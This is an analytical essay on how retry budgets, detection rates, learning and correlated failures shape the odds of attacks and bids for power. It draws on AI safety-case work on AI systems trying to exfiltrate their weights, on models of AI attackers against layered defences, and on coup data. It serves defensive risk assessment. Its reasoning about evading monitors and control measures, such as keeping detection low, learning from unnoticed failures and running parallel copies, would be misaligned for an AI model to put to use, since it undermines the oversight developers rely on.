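# Retries, parallel attempts and the cost of failure in AI bids for power

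## What a failed attempt costs

An AI system, or a person using one, may try to take control that nobody gave it. The target could be as small as the password to one server or as large as a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an actor could take control of the world if it tried. Writers on AI safety often ask whether a system would be capable enough to succeed. The capability it needs depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. An actor that can fail a hundred times without consequences needs far less skill than one that gets a single chance.

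An *attempt* is one try at gaining access, resources or control that nobody gave the actor. The actor may be a person, a group or an *agent*, which is an AI model with tools that let it take many actions towards a goal. An actor's *retry budget* is the number of attempts it can make before someone stops it or it runs out of resources.

### Two sayings

The older of two opposing sayings about attackers and defenders comes from the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In September 1984, its member Patrick Magee hid a time bomb in the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher would stay for her party's conference. The bomb exploded on 12 October and killed five people, but Thatcher survived. According to McIntyre's *The Iron Lady and the IRA* (2024), the group claimed the attack later that day, saying "we only have to be lucky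 once" and telling the government that it would have to be lucky always. People in computer security make the same argument and call it the defender's dilemma. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that attackers "need only succeed once" while defenders have a vast surface to secure.

Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intruders on computer networks, argued in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) that attackers face an "intruder's dilemma" that matches the defender's. The defender needs to detect only one of the traces an intruder leaves to start responding, and the more machines the intruder takes over, the more likely someone is to notice. Bejtlich added that the defender must be able to see what happens on those machines, which a security team often cannot arrange because other departments own them.

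The aftermath of the Brighton bombing fits Bejtlich's saying well. Police sifted almost 900 tonnes of rubble by hand, and a forensic expert, David Tadd, found Magee's palm print on the hotel's registration card. According to the New Statesman (2023), Tadd matched it with a print that police in Norwich had taken decades before. Magee had since returned to Britain for a campaign of sixteen bombs. In June 1985, officers trailing another IRA man saw him meet Magee, whom they recognised at once. They followed the pair to a flat in Glasgow and arrested five people there. A list in the flat led them to a bomb already in place in a London hotel. One trace from one failed attempt was enough to get Magee caught, but the IRA lost only a unit and still had other members, so the number of retries available depends on whether one counts the man or the organisation.

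### Strongest link and weakest link

On the *strongest-link reading*, the best attempt or capability decides whether a bid for power succeeds, while on the *weakest-link reading*, the worst attempt or the poorest needed capability decides it.

Seizing a company's servers might involve finding flaws in software, deceiving the staff and hiding the traces. If an actor needs all three skills, its weakest one limits how far it gets. But if it is so good at finding flaws that it never has to deal with the staff, its success depends mainly on that skill. Similarly, if an actor makes twenty attempts of uneven quality and failures have no consequences, only the best attempt matters. But if one clumsy attempt gets it locked out for good, it may never make the other nineteen.

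Both readings have a precedent in economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, such as a flood defence, which everyone in a community enjoys no matter who paid for them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the community gets the sum of its members' contributions, but Hirshleifer examined other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, which Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to a diagram in the first paper, wrote as X = min xᵢ. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) describes Hirshleifer's example of a ring of dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the weakest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest contribution, X = max xᵢ. This rule suits a search for a single great prize, such as a cure for a disease, that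 any one person's effort might win.

Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good less when the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone (the weakest-link rule) than when contributions add up, and more when only the largest contribution counts (the best-shot rule). Under the weakest-link rule, a family that skimps on its stretch of an island's dike floods itself along with everyone else. A laboratory under the best-shot rule has less reason to look for a cure if it expects another laboratory to find one.

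*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) adds an enemy to Hirshleifer's community, which had none. The defender has to hold every one of several fronts (weakest-link), while the attacker has to break through at only one (best-shot). Each side chooses how much to spend on each front, and its chance of winning there equals its share of the two sides' total spending on that front. If there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero even if it has an advantage at each of them, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

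Kovenock and colleagues, who restated the model and tested it in a laboratory, give an example with four targets. The defender values keeping them all at 200, and the attacker values breaking one at 40. In equilibrium the defender spends about 16.1 on each target and the attacker about 3.2, so the defender wins any given target five times in six. It holds all four with probability (5/6)⁴, or 48%, so it loses slightly more often than it wins despite outspending the attacker five to one at every target. If the attacker's prize doubles to 80, the defender gives up all four targets without a fight one time in six, and otherwise spends, on average, exactly what it gains. In general, the defender's payoff is zero once its valuation is below n − 1 times the attacker's, where n is the number of targets.

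The model's attacker spreads its effort over all the targets, but more than half of the time, students in the laboratory attacked at most one target. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that the students found it natural to concentrate their effort because one success was enough to win.

The model's assumptions also favour the attacker. Both sides move only once, at the same time. A defeated attacker loses only what it spent, and nobody investigates the failed attempt afterwards.

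### The chance of at least one success

The arithmetic behind the IRA's saying is short. Suppose that every try succeeds with probability p and that no try affects any other. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. What remains is the chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each try has a probability p = 1% of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a hundred tries and 99.3% over five hundred. It passes 50% on the sixty-ninth try. To hold the overall risk at 1% over a hundred tries, a defender has to cut the chance of success per try from 1% to about 0.01%.

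The same formula applies to Bejtlich's saying. If an intruder leaves a hundred traces and the defender has an independent 1% chance of noticing each, the defender has a 63% chance of noticing at least one.

How much extra attempts help depends on whether they are independent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, reported that sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards of AI models around half the time when they had ten attempts. If the ten attempts were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of success, and a hundred attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. But attackers would also succeed around half the time if half of the safeguards failed against any serious attacker and the other half never failed. In that case, ninety extra attempts would add nothing. *Correlated failure* occurs when several attempts fail for a shared reason, so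 that more attempts of the same kind add little. It is an obvious possibility when the attackers are all instances of one AI model.

The formula also leaves out the defender's reaction. A failed attempt may alert someone, and models that include detection produce quite different estimates of how many attempts are worth making. Failure may also bring punishment, which can leave the actor worse off than if it had never tried. The value of p can also change between attempts, since the attacker can raise it by learning why the last attempt failed and the defender can lower it by learning how it was carried out.

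### Four questions to ask of any case

Which reading fits a given campaign is thus a matter of fact about that campaign, and four questions bring out most of the relevant facts:

- What does an attempt cost?
- Does anyone see the failure?
- Does being seen stop further attempts?
- What does the attempter learn?

The Brighton bombing took long preparation and exposed the bombers to capture. The IRA scouted the party conferences of 1982 and 1983 before the attack, and Magee spent three nights in the hotel. Nobody could overlook the explosion. Police took months to identify Magee as the bomber, but doing so eventually led them to stop him and the four others in the flat.

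An attempt may take an AI agent a few minutes of computing. Whether anyone notices a failure depends on where the agent is running and on what people record and read. Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems, and a failed attempt there can look much like an ordinary error.

An AI model consists of learned numbers called *weights*, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model share the same weights. If an operator catches one copy misbehaving and shuts it down, others may carry on elsewhere. A *terminal detection* is one that ends the whole campaign, not just the detected attempt. Bejtlich's single trace is enough to start a response, but that falls far short of ending the campaign.

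An agent that reads an error message can adjust its next attempt within seconds. Other copies benefit only if the lesson reaches them. If the defender notices the failure, it learns too, so the attacker may face a harder target despite what it learned.

### Many steps and many doors

The claims that "attackers must penetrate all defenses" and that "attackers only need one success" can both be true of the same contest. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected both from the literature on computer attack. His paper *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the first among nine arguments that favour the defence and the second among nine that favour the offence.

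The first claim is about a single campaign, which one misstep can foil. An intruder may have to contact a machine without setting off the firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus program, and then issue commands without looking unusual to the monitoring system. The second claim is that an intruder whose campaign fails can start again elsewhere, and for many purposes needs only one campaign to work.

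An intruder who gets past each of five defences 40% of the time gets past all five about 1% of the time. But it needs only one campaign to succeed, so if it can run a hundred independent campaigns at no penalty, its overall chance of success is roughly 64%. Retries are worthless if the intruder cannot get past one of the defences at all, because its chance of success is then zero in every campaign. Some targets have only one step. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a software flaw that by itself let attackers read other users' private information.

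How much a series of campaigns favours the attacker depends on what carries over from one to the next. According to Lohn, a failure does an attacker little harm unless it reveals techniques or equipment the attacker wanted to use again. Defenders share what they discover, often automatically, so a method that one of them catches may stop working against many others. Attackers therefore sometimes hold a technique back for fear of "burning" it. More attempts also give defenders more chances to trace the attack to its source and disable the machines behind it.

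How often an attacker must succeed also depends on its goal. A thief who wants one file needs to succeed only once. An intruder who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defender finds and removes it, and if it has a deadline, the defender can win by delaying it. Lasting control over an institution or a country looks more like staying in the network than like stealing the file, so the IRA's saying is a poorer guide to bids for power than to assassinations.

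It is unclear whether better AI would favor attackers or defenders. Lohn imagines a weak attacking agent that knows a thousand techniques and a strong defending agent that has blocked a million. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker can get in. This argument holds if the two agents find techniques more or less at random. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does, every technique the attacker knows is already blocked.

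Lohn's paper gave no single answer on whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. By December 2025 Lohn was more worried about one defence, the layering of protections known as defence in depth. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which Lohn argued that this strategy was breaking down against attackers who adapt and operate at large scale. Layers can slow an intruder until someone catches it, but this works less well against faster attackers. Layers can also make any one campaign unlikely to get through them all, which is less protection when attackers can run many more campaigns.

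## The arithmetic of repeated attempts against layered defences

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ fits an attacker that can keep trying whatever happens. The attacker's chance of at least one success rises with every try and approaches 100%. If a defender can catch the attacker and stop further attempts, the chance levels off below 100%, sometimes far below.

### Success before capture

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an AI developer could write one. Part of the argument concerns AI systems that try on their own to do something disastrous, such as copying their weights out of the company's servers. Clymer and colleagues rejected 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as an estimate of the chance that at least one system succeeds, partly because developers may notice failed attempts and react to them.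 The formula assumes that each of n systems has an independent chance p of succeeding.

They worked through a deliberately extreme reaction, which they called "one and done". As soon as the developer observes one clear and competent attempt, it withdraws all its AI systems until evaluators have approved the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

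Let s be the chance that a single try succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. With the remaining probability, 1 − s − c, the try fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where it started. Call its chance of ever succeeding P. Either it succeeds on this try, or it fails unnoticed and faces the same prospects again:

P = s + (1 − s − c)P

Collecting the P terms on one side gives P(s + c) = s, and so

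P = s/(s + c)

Attempts that fail unnoticed don't affect the attacker's eventual odds of success, which depend only on the ratio of s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to c, the chance that it gets the attacker caught. A more cautious attacker that halves both s and c has the same odds but takes twice as long on average.

Suppose s is 1% and c is 10%. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 1/11, or about 9%, and its campaign lasts nine tries on average. If c is only 0.1%, the chance rises to 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the average campaign lasts 91 tries, although the attacker is no more likely to succeed on any single try. Even with a retry budget of 100, this second attacker succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 63% for an attacker that has the same budget and can't be caught.

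Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. If the system is sure to try, the formula gives a P that low only when the developer catches at least 999 attempts for every one that succeeds. The developer can also argue that the system is unlikely to make a competent attempt, which would lower the overall risk in proportion.

To estimate s and c, Clymer and colleagues would have a team of testers list the strategies open to the system and build mock tasks around them. The testers would assume the system pursues its best strategy, then count how often it succeeds and how often they catch it.

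### Detections that do not end the campaign

Real responses will probably be less drastic than "one and done". A developer might withdraw only some of its systems, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, or use more computing power for monitoring and carry on.

One extra term covers such cases. It is not in their paper, but it takes only the same algebra. Suppose that a detection ends the whole campaign with probability h, and that otherwise the attacker carries on as before. A try now brings the campaign to an end in failure with probability ch instead of c, so

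P = s/(s + ch)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s) and a 10% chance of being caught (c), and each detection has a 10% chance of ending the campaign (h), the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 50%. It would be 9% if every detection ended the campaign, even though the defender would catch the same share of attempts. If h falls to 1%, the attacker's chance rises to 91%, the same as if the defender caught only one attempt in a thousand but ended the campaign each time. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows what happens after a detection.

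Whether the strongest-link or the weakest-link reading fits a campaign depends on how s compares with ch. If ch is much larger than s, a terminal detection will probably come before a success, so clumsy tries are too risky for the attacker. If s is much larger than ch, the attacker can fail many times and keep trying until one attempt works. If the two are equal, success and terminal detection are equally likely to come first.

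An attacker's tries usually vary in quality. If good and bad ones come in random order, the formula still holds with the averages of s and c. The attacker with a 91% chance has s at 1% and c at 0.1%, and every detection is terminal. If one try in ten is clumsy and carries a 10% risk of capture, the average c rises to 1.09% and the attacker's chance drops to 48%. Exceptionally good tries raise the average s in the same way, so an attacker with s at 1% and c at 10% raises its chance from 9% to 16% if one try in ten has a 10% chance of success.

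### What an unnoticed failure teaches

The calculations so far assume that an AI system learns nothing from earlier attempts. Clymer and colleagues warn that this is unrealistic, because an AI system that fails without getting caught may learn how the control measures work and do better next time. They suggest giving the system a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

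A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose s starts at 1%, c stays at 10%, and each unnoticed failure raises s by one percentage point. The attacker's overall chance of success is then about 35% instead of 9%. Testers who looked only at first attempts would report 9%. Testers who allowed ten practice attempts would measure s at 11% and report 11/21, or 52%, which is too high, but overestimating the risk is the safer error.

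The number of practice attempts testers should allow depends on how long a real campaign could last. If c, the chance of detection per attempt, is 10%, the chance of escaping detection for twenty attempts is only 12%, so a few dozen practice attempts would be plenty, but testers would have to allow hundreds if c were 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that the developer can act between attempts, which may be impossible if the attacker is very fast or many copies strike at once.

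### Blockade and delay

Clymer and colleagues' formula treats the defence as a single obstacle, but most organisations use several layers. Today's largest attacks come from worms and networks of hijacked computers, which repeat one technique, so against a given target the attempts typically all fail or all succeed. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) modelled what would happen to layered defences if AI agents attacked on the same scale but made each attempt different.

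The model builds on two strategies from *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019). A *blockade* relies on stopping every attacker at some layer, while a *delay* strategy relies on catching the attacker in time.

For the blockade, suppose that each of n defences fails against a given attack with probability p, independently of the others. The attack gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance L that at least one of N independent attacks gets through is then

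L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success, with pⁿ in place of p. If each defence fails 40% of the time, going from five defences to ten cuts the chance of at least one breach in a hundred attacks from 64% to 1%.

While L is small, it is roughly N times pⁿ, so adding one defence lets the defender withstand 1/p times as many attacks at the same risk. In one of Lohn's illustrations, each defence fails 43% of the time, and ten of them hold the risk from five attacks at 0.1%. By the same equation, holding the risk at that level against five million attacks would take 27 such defences, or ten that each fail 11% of the time.

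Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in the number of attacks. But going from ten defences to 27 is a small increase only when compared with a millionfold increase in attacks. Lohn notes that defences may slow computers down, annoy users and cost money, so an organisation may not be able to add many.

Using the average p for every defence overstates the chance of getting past them all when some defences are stronger than others. Suppose one defence never fails and another always does. Their average p is 50%, so the formula gives a 25% chance of getting past both, but the real chance is zero.

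The blockade equation contains no detection at all. In the delay strategy, detection does all the work. Let λ be the rate at which the defender detects an attacker busy with one defence, and τ the time the attacker needs to overcome it. The attacker gets past one defence unseen with probability e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718, and past n of them with probability e^(−λτn). With N attacks,

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))ᴺ

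The product λτ is the time the attacker takes to overcome a defence divided by the average time the defender takes to notice. When it equals 1, the attacker gets past each defence unseen 37% of the time. At that rate, the defender needs 21 defences to keep the risk of a breach at 0.1% against a million attacks, and 35 against a trillion.

The result depends far more on relative speed than on the number of attacks. If attackers become twice as fast while the defender's speed stays the same, λτ falls to 0.5 and the defender needs twice as many defences. If the defender stays at 21 defences, each attack becomes about 36,000 times more likely to succeed.

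### An attacker that learns

In the blockade, an attacker that beats fourteen of fifteen defences and fails at the last gains nothing for its next try. In Lohn's third version of the model, the attacker works on each defence until it breaks, and it then stays broken for that attacker. In the extreme case, every defence holds once and the attacker knows how to beat it the second time, so n defences take only 2n tries.

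More generally, each try breaks the defence with probability p. The attacker then fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it breaks one defence. For n defences, the expected number of failures is

n(1 − p)/p

With fifteen defences and a 5% chance of breaking each one per try, each defence takes 20 tries on average, of which 19 fail, so the attacker can expect 285 failures in all. An attacker with no memory, which had to beat all fifteen in a single run, would need about 33 billion billion runs on average.

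No stack of defences can hold out indefinitely against an attacker with a memory, so the defender has to catch it. Lohn gives the defender a chance d of detecting the attacker at each failure, and puts the attacker's chance b of getting through unseen at

b = (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

The chance that at least one of N attackers gets through is then 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ. When the defender discovers an attacker, the defender throws it out and repairs everything it has broken. The attacker may come back, but it has to start from the beginning, so Lohn counts it as a new one.

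Lohn's main example has 100,000 attackers and fifteen defences. Each defence takes about 20 tries to break, and each failure carries a 5% risk of detection. With 19 failures before each success, a single attacker gets through all fifteen defences undetected with probability 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 does so is 4.4%, which Lohn reports as less than 5%.

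Doubling the number of defences cuts the risk to about 1 in 100 million, by Lohn's rounded figure. Doubling either the number of tries each defence takes or the detection rate has about the same effect. Doubling the number of attackers as well only doubles the risk, to about 1 in 50 million.

Lohn condenses this into a rule of thumb that, for hard defences with weak detection, nd/p − ln N should exceed 1, preferably by a few. In the example, the difference is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5.

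### Lucky attackers

The figure of less than 5% is much too low. Lohn's equation uses the average number of failures for every attacker, but some attackers are lucky and need fewer. In the example, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 75, so an attacker that needs only 200 failures instead of 285 is not unusual, and it is about 80 times more likely to get through unseen than one that needs 285. The few attackers that succeed are mostly lucky ones, with about 140 failures on average.

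Clymer and colleagues' formula gives the exact answer. At each defence, the attacker either breaks it or gets caught first. A try breaks the defence with probability p, which is 5%. It fails and leads to detection with probability (1 − p)d, which is 4.75%. The attacker therefore beats each defence before the defender catches it with probability

p/(p + (1 − p)d) = 0.05/0.0975, or about 51%

The attacker has to do this fifteen times in a row, and its chance of succeeding is 0.513¹⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. That is a hundred times higher than Lohn's equation gives. With 100,000 attackers, the defender should expect four or five breaches, and the chance of at least one is 99%.

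| Version of the example | Chance of a breach by Lohn's equation | Chance of a breach with luck included |
|---|---|---|
| 15 defences, 20 tries each, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 defences | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 40 tries per defence | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| 10% detection | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |

Lohn cites Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, to show that treating all defences as equally hard is a cautious assumption. The same theorem shows that averaging over the attackers' luck is incautious. The two calculations give similar results only if d is much smaller than p.

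Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Each additional defence still cuts the risk roughly in half, and 22 defences are enough to bring it below 5%. But the correction changes the advice about where to spend money. By Lohn's equation, more defences, harder defences and better detection are about equally good. When luck is included, doubling the number of defences reduces the risk about fifty times as much as doubling either of the others.

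Since Lohn counts a returning attacker as a new one, the 100,000 campaigns could all come from a single attacker that nobody stops permanently. The term h again applies, here as the chance that a discovery stops the attacker permanently. If one discovery in a hundred does so, for instance because the police arrest the attacker or a cloud company cuts off its computers, its chance of ever breaking in is 0.4%. If one in ten thousand does, the chance is 31%. A 1% chance per discovery of stopping the attacker permanently protects this defender about as well as ten more layers of defence.

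### When layers share a flaw

These calculations multiply the chance of beating one layer by the chance of beating the next, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that all fifteen layers in Lohn's example have the same flaw, perhaps because they all rely on the same login system. Once an attacker has found the flaw at the first layer, it can use it to get through the other fourteen. Its chance of getting in unseen is then 51% instead of 1 in 22,000. With ten attackers, the chance of at least one breach is 99.9%, and adding another fifteen layers with the same flaw would not reduce it.

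Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for most of the risk. Thirty independent layers keep the risk from 100,000 attackers at 1 in 5,000. If there is a 1% chance that all thirty share a flaw, the risk rises to about 1%, which is fifty times as high. More layers cannot bring the risk below 1%, so the defender would do better to look for a shared flaw.

Most real cases will lie somewhere between full independence and a single shared flaw. Lohn's 2019 paper models them with a dependence factor f. The first defence fails with probability p, and once one defence has failed, the next fails with probability fp. The chance that all n defences fail is therefore fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ. If five defences each fail 40% of the time and are independent, f is 1 and an attack gets past all five 1% of the time. If f is 1.5, the figure is 5%, and the defender would need nine defences to match five independent ones.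 If f is 2.5, the five protect no better than one.

Nuclear engineers have long had the same problem with backup equipment. A risk-assessment handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a simple method, the beta factor model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures disables the whole group at once. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a third pump would barely lower that rate. The handbook mentions a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant, where one pump had an electric motor and another a steam turbine, a difference that should help prevent joint failures. Both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

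Many programs can share a security flaw because they depend on the same software library. Lohn adds in a 2025 paper that programmers also copy the same faulty examples from popular teaching websites. AI could make this worse if a few models write most of the code and repeat the same mistakes, though developers could also instruct them to vary their designs. Similarly, AI models that monitor other AI systems may all miss the same things if developers train them on similar data. Clymer and colleagues recommend training each monitor on different data, and they think developers could easily test whether this works.

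Similarity among attackers helps the defender, because attackers that share a method tend to fail together. In Lohn's 2019 calculations, this benefit is larger than the harm from similarity among the defences.

### Repair after discovery

The attacker with a memory loses all its progress when the defender discovers it. To undo that progress, the defender has to work out from its records which defences the attacker has broken and then repair all of them. The repairs Lohn lists are resetting passwords, changing permissions, patching software and writing new detection rules.

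If the defender only removes the attacker and repairs nothing, the attacker can resume where it left off. In the example, a single attacker then gets past all fifteen defences after 285 failures on average, and the defender will have discovered it about fourteen times. If the defender repairs all but five of the defences, the attacker's next campaign has a 1 in 800 chance of success, compared with 1 in 22,000 if all fifteen are repaired. If twelve stay broken, the chance is 13%. Incomplete repair played a part in a real case in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

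Defenders have ordinary reasons for repairing slowly or incompletely. They have to keep their systems running, and a security update can itself cause damage. Lohn's 2025 paper gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded airlines in 2024. Staff may need permission to wipe an infected machine, and hardware flaws are hard to patch. An attacker may also leave a hidden way back in, which the defender has to find before closing it.

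In another of Lohn's 2019 models, attackers keep breaking defences while the defender keeps finding and repairing them. If finding and repairing takes ten times as long as breaking, one attacker keeps about ten defences broken at any time, so the defender needs more than ten. The number of broken defences grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so a hundred thousand attackers would keep a million broken. In the learning model with full repair, only 22 defences are needed to hold the risk below 5% against that many attackers. Lohn compares continual repair to whack-a-mole and considers it untenable for organisations that face many threats, unless they can slow attackers down a great deal and repair quickly.

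The 2026 model underestimates the benefit of repair in one respect. It treats each attacker's progress separately, so repairs made after discovering one attacker do nothing to stop another. In practice, as Lohn points out, resetting a password shuts out everyone who has found it, and patching a program stops everyone who relied on the flaw. One attacker's mistake can therefore shut out others that use the same way in.

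## Coups since 1945

A *coup d'état* is an attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of their own government by illegal means. Researchers have counted coups, both failed and successful, more thoroughly than any other kind of bid for power. Their lists give real success rates, whereas the rates in the models above are assumptions. Historians also know what happened to many of the plotters afterwards.

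### How often coups fail

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. In 472 of them the plotters took power, and in 408 they tried and failed. The remaining 281 were conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Of the 880 attempts, 54% succeeded.

In Colpus, another dataset, which starts in 1946, about half of all attempts also failed. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) extended its regional totals to the end of 2022. They add up to 593 attempts: 222 in Africa, 194 in the Americas, 85 in Asia, 53 in the Middle East and 39 in Europe.

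A success rate of about half, far above the 1% per try in the earlier examples, overstates how easy coups are. Officers who expect a firing squad if they fail will wait until their chances look good, or give up the idea, and a coup that nobody attempted does not count as a failure. When failure has severe consequences, people make few attempts, and those are more likely to succeed than the ones they passed up.

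If conspiracies count as failures, the success rate in the Cline Center's data falls to 41%. The difference is larger in Africa. *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005) uses records that the political scientist Patrick McGowan collected from published sources. For 1960 to 2001, they list 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that never led to an attempt. The success rate is 43% for attempts alone, but only 24% if the plots count as failures. A government that hears of a plot early can stop it, so for many plotters the riskiest stage comes before the attempt.

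Plots are also the least reliable part of the record. Collier and Hoeffler point out that news of a foiled plot can only come from the government, which may have invented it as an excuse to remove its enemies. Some real plots are missing because the plotters dropped them and kept quiet. The Center for Systemic Peace is confident that its own list includes every successful coup, less confident about failed attempts and least confident about plots. Even the lists of attempts keep growing. In its 2025 and 2026 updates, the Cline Center added 161 events, 113 of which it found in two other research teams' data.

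The researchers also disagree on what counts as success. Powell and Thyne, political scientists who maintain another widely used list, require the plotters to hold power for at least seven days. The Center for Systemic Peace requires a month. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added it to their list and planned to record the outcome within a week.

### Why coups cluster

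Burkina Faso had three coup plots, one failed attempt and one successful coup in 1983, and Togo had five attempted coups in 1991. Londregan and Poole studied this clustering in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), using political and economic data from 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, but coups might also make countries poor, so Londregan and Poole allowed for influence in both directions. They found that poverty strongly raises the risk of a coup and that one coup makes further coups more likely. They found little evidence that coups slow later growth, although people often describe poverty and coups as causing each other.

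Collier and Hoeffler measured the clustering in Africa. They divided each year into five 73-day periods and recorded whether a coup plot came to light in each, also counting failed attempts and successful coups as plots. A country with average characteristics had a 2.17% risk of a plot per period. Applying the formula for at least one success gives a risk of 10.4% per year and 42% over five years. The five-year risk of a rebellion was about 14%.

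The risk fell by 63% if the time since the last plot doubled. Doubling income per head lowered it by only 14%, and neither political repression nor inequality had a significant effect. When Collier and Hoeffler reran the analysis with whole years as the unit, the time since the last plot stayed significant while the economic factors did not. (A classic study that The Globalist cites gives income a larger role, with a 40% to 70% lower risk for each doubling, but it looked only at successful military coups.)

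The 63% may not show how much one coup affects the chance of another. Collier and Hoeffler's measure counts successes, failures and foiled plots alike, and these may have opposite effects. Some of the clustering may also have causes other than earlier coups.

Suppose half of all countries have a 20% risk of a coup attempt every year, the other half have a 1% risk, and no attempt affects another. A country that had an attempt last year is probably one of the risky ones, so its average risk this year is 19%. For a country without one, it is 9.5%. A recent attempt therefore appears to double the risk, although it has no effect on it. Statisticians try to correct for this by including income, ethnic divisions and similar features in their models, but they can't adjust for differences they haven't measured.

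One such feature is the army's position in politics. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project covering 150 countries over four decades, found that military influence in government was more than six times as important as any other predictor. A coup in the past five years was also among the four strongest. But armies often owe their influence to earlier coups, so it is hard to say how much of that influence is a lasting feature and how much is a result of those coups.

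A *successful* coup probably does make the next one more likely. Collier and Hoeffler argue that an army's sense that removing the government would be wrong is normally the government's protection. A ruler who came to power in a coup has to claim that the coup was legitimate, and the next group of officers can make the same claim. Such a ruler also lives among people who have just shown that they can carry out a coup. In Mali, Colonel Assimi Goïta helped to overthrow the president in August 2020, became vice president of the interim government, and overthrew that government nine months later. In Algeria, Colonel Tahar Zbiri's support was critical to the coup that brought Houari Boumédiène to power in 1965. Zbiri, who commanded the army, then gained power at Boumédiène's expense and sent tanks against him in December 1967.

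### What rulers do after a failed coup

Loyal police and air force units drove back Zbiri's tanks before they reached their goal. Boumédiène then abolished the army's general staff, took direct command of the armed forces and put loyalists in the key posts. A failed coup shows a ruler which officers are disloyal and provides an excuse to remove them. Officers who stayed out of it have less reason to object, because they have just seen that a rival faction could have taken their places.

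Political scientists measure how far a dictator has escaped the control of other powerful people with a *personalism* score from 0 to 1. It is based on eight signs, such as whether the dictator personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty and alone decides who gets high office. In data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2010, the score rises by 0.009 in an average year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 when the dictator survives one. In a statistical model of the three years before and after a failed coup, the score is 0.37 at the time of the coup and 0.50 two years later. Most of the change is in the dictator's control over the security forces, and purges alone do not explain it.

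Dictators who are already grabbing power may provoke coups, in which case the score would have risen anyway. To test this, researchers compared 23 periods of rule that included a failed coup with a weighted mix of others in which a coup had succeeded. They reasoned that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The groups' scores moved together before the failed coups, and a year afterwards the first group's score was 0.06 higher. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no such effect, which fits the idea that a failed coup matters because it exposes disloyal insiders. The long-run effect is weaker and only borderline statistically significant.

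Sierra Leone is an extreme case. In March 1971, soldiers attacked the residence of Siaka Stevens, the prime minister, and the army's commander, John Bangura, took over the coup. It nearly succeeded, but another senior officer denounced it in a broadcast and the rest turned on Bangura. Within a month, Stevens had brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea, proposed a new paramilitary force and pushed through a constitution that made him executive president. The personalism score rose from 0.25 to 0.59. The attempt was the last in a series of coups that had begun in 1967, and Stevens stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

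Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, asked whether purges help rulers who survive a failed coup stay in office. They expected leaders who purged more severely to last longer, since a purge removes rivals and frightens anyone with similar plans. Their evidence suggests that purges do help. However, a purge can miss some of the conspirators and turn other people against the ruler. A ruler strong enough to carry out a severe purge might also have lasted without one. Muammar Gaddafi reorganised Libya's regime after a failed coup in 1975, but faced further attempts in 1980 and 1993. After each attempt, he relied more heavily on special units and relatives, and he stayed in power until the civil war of 2011.

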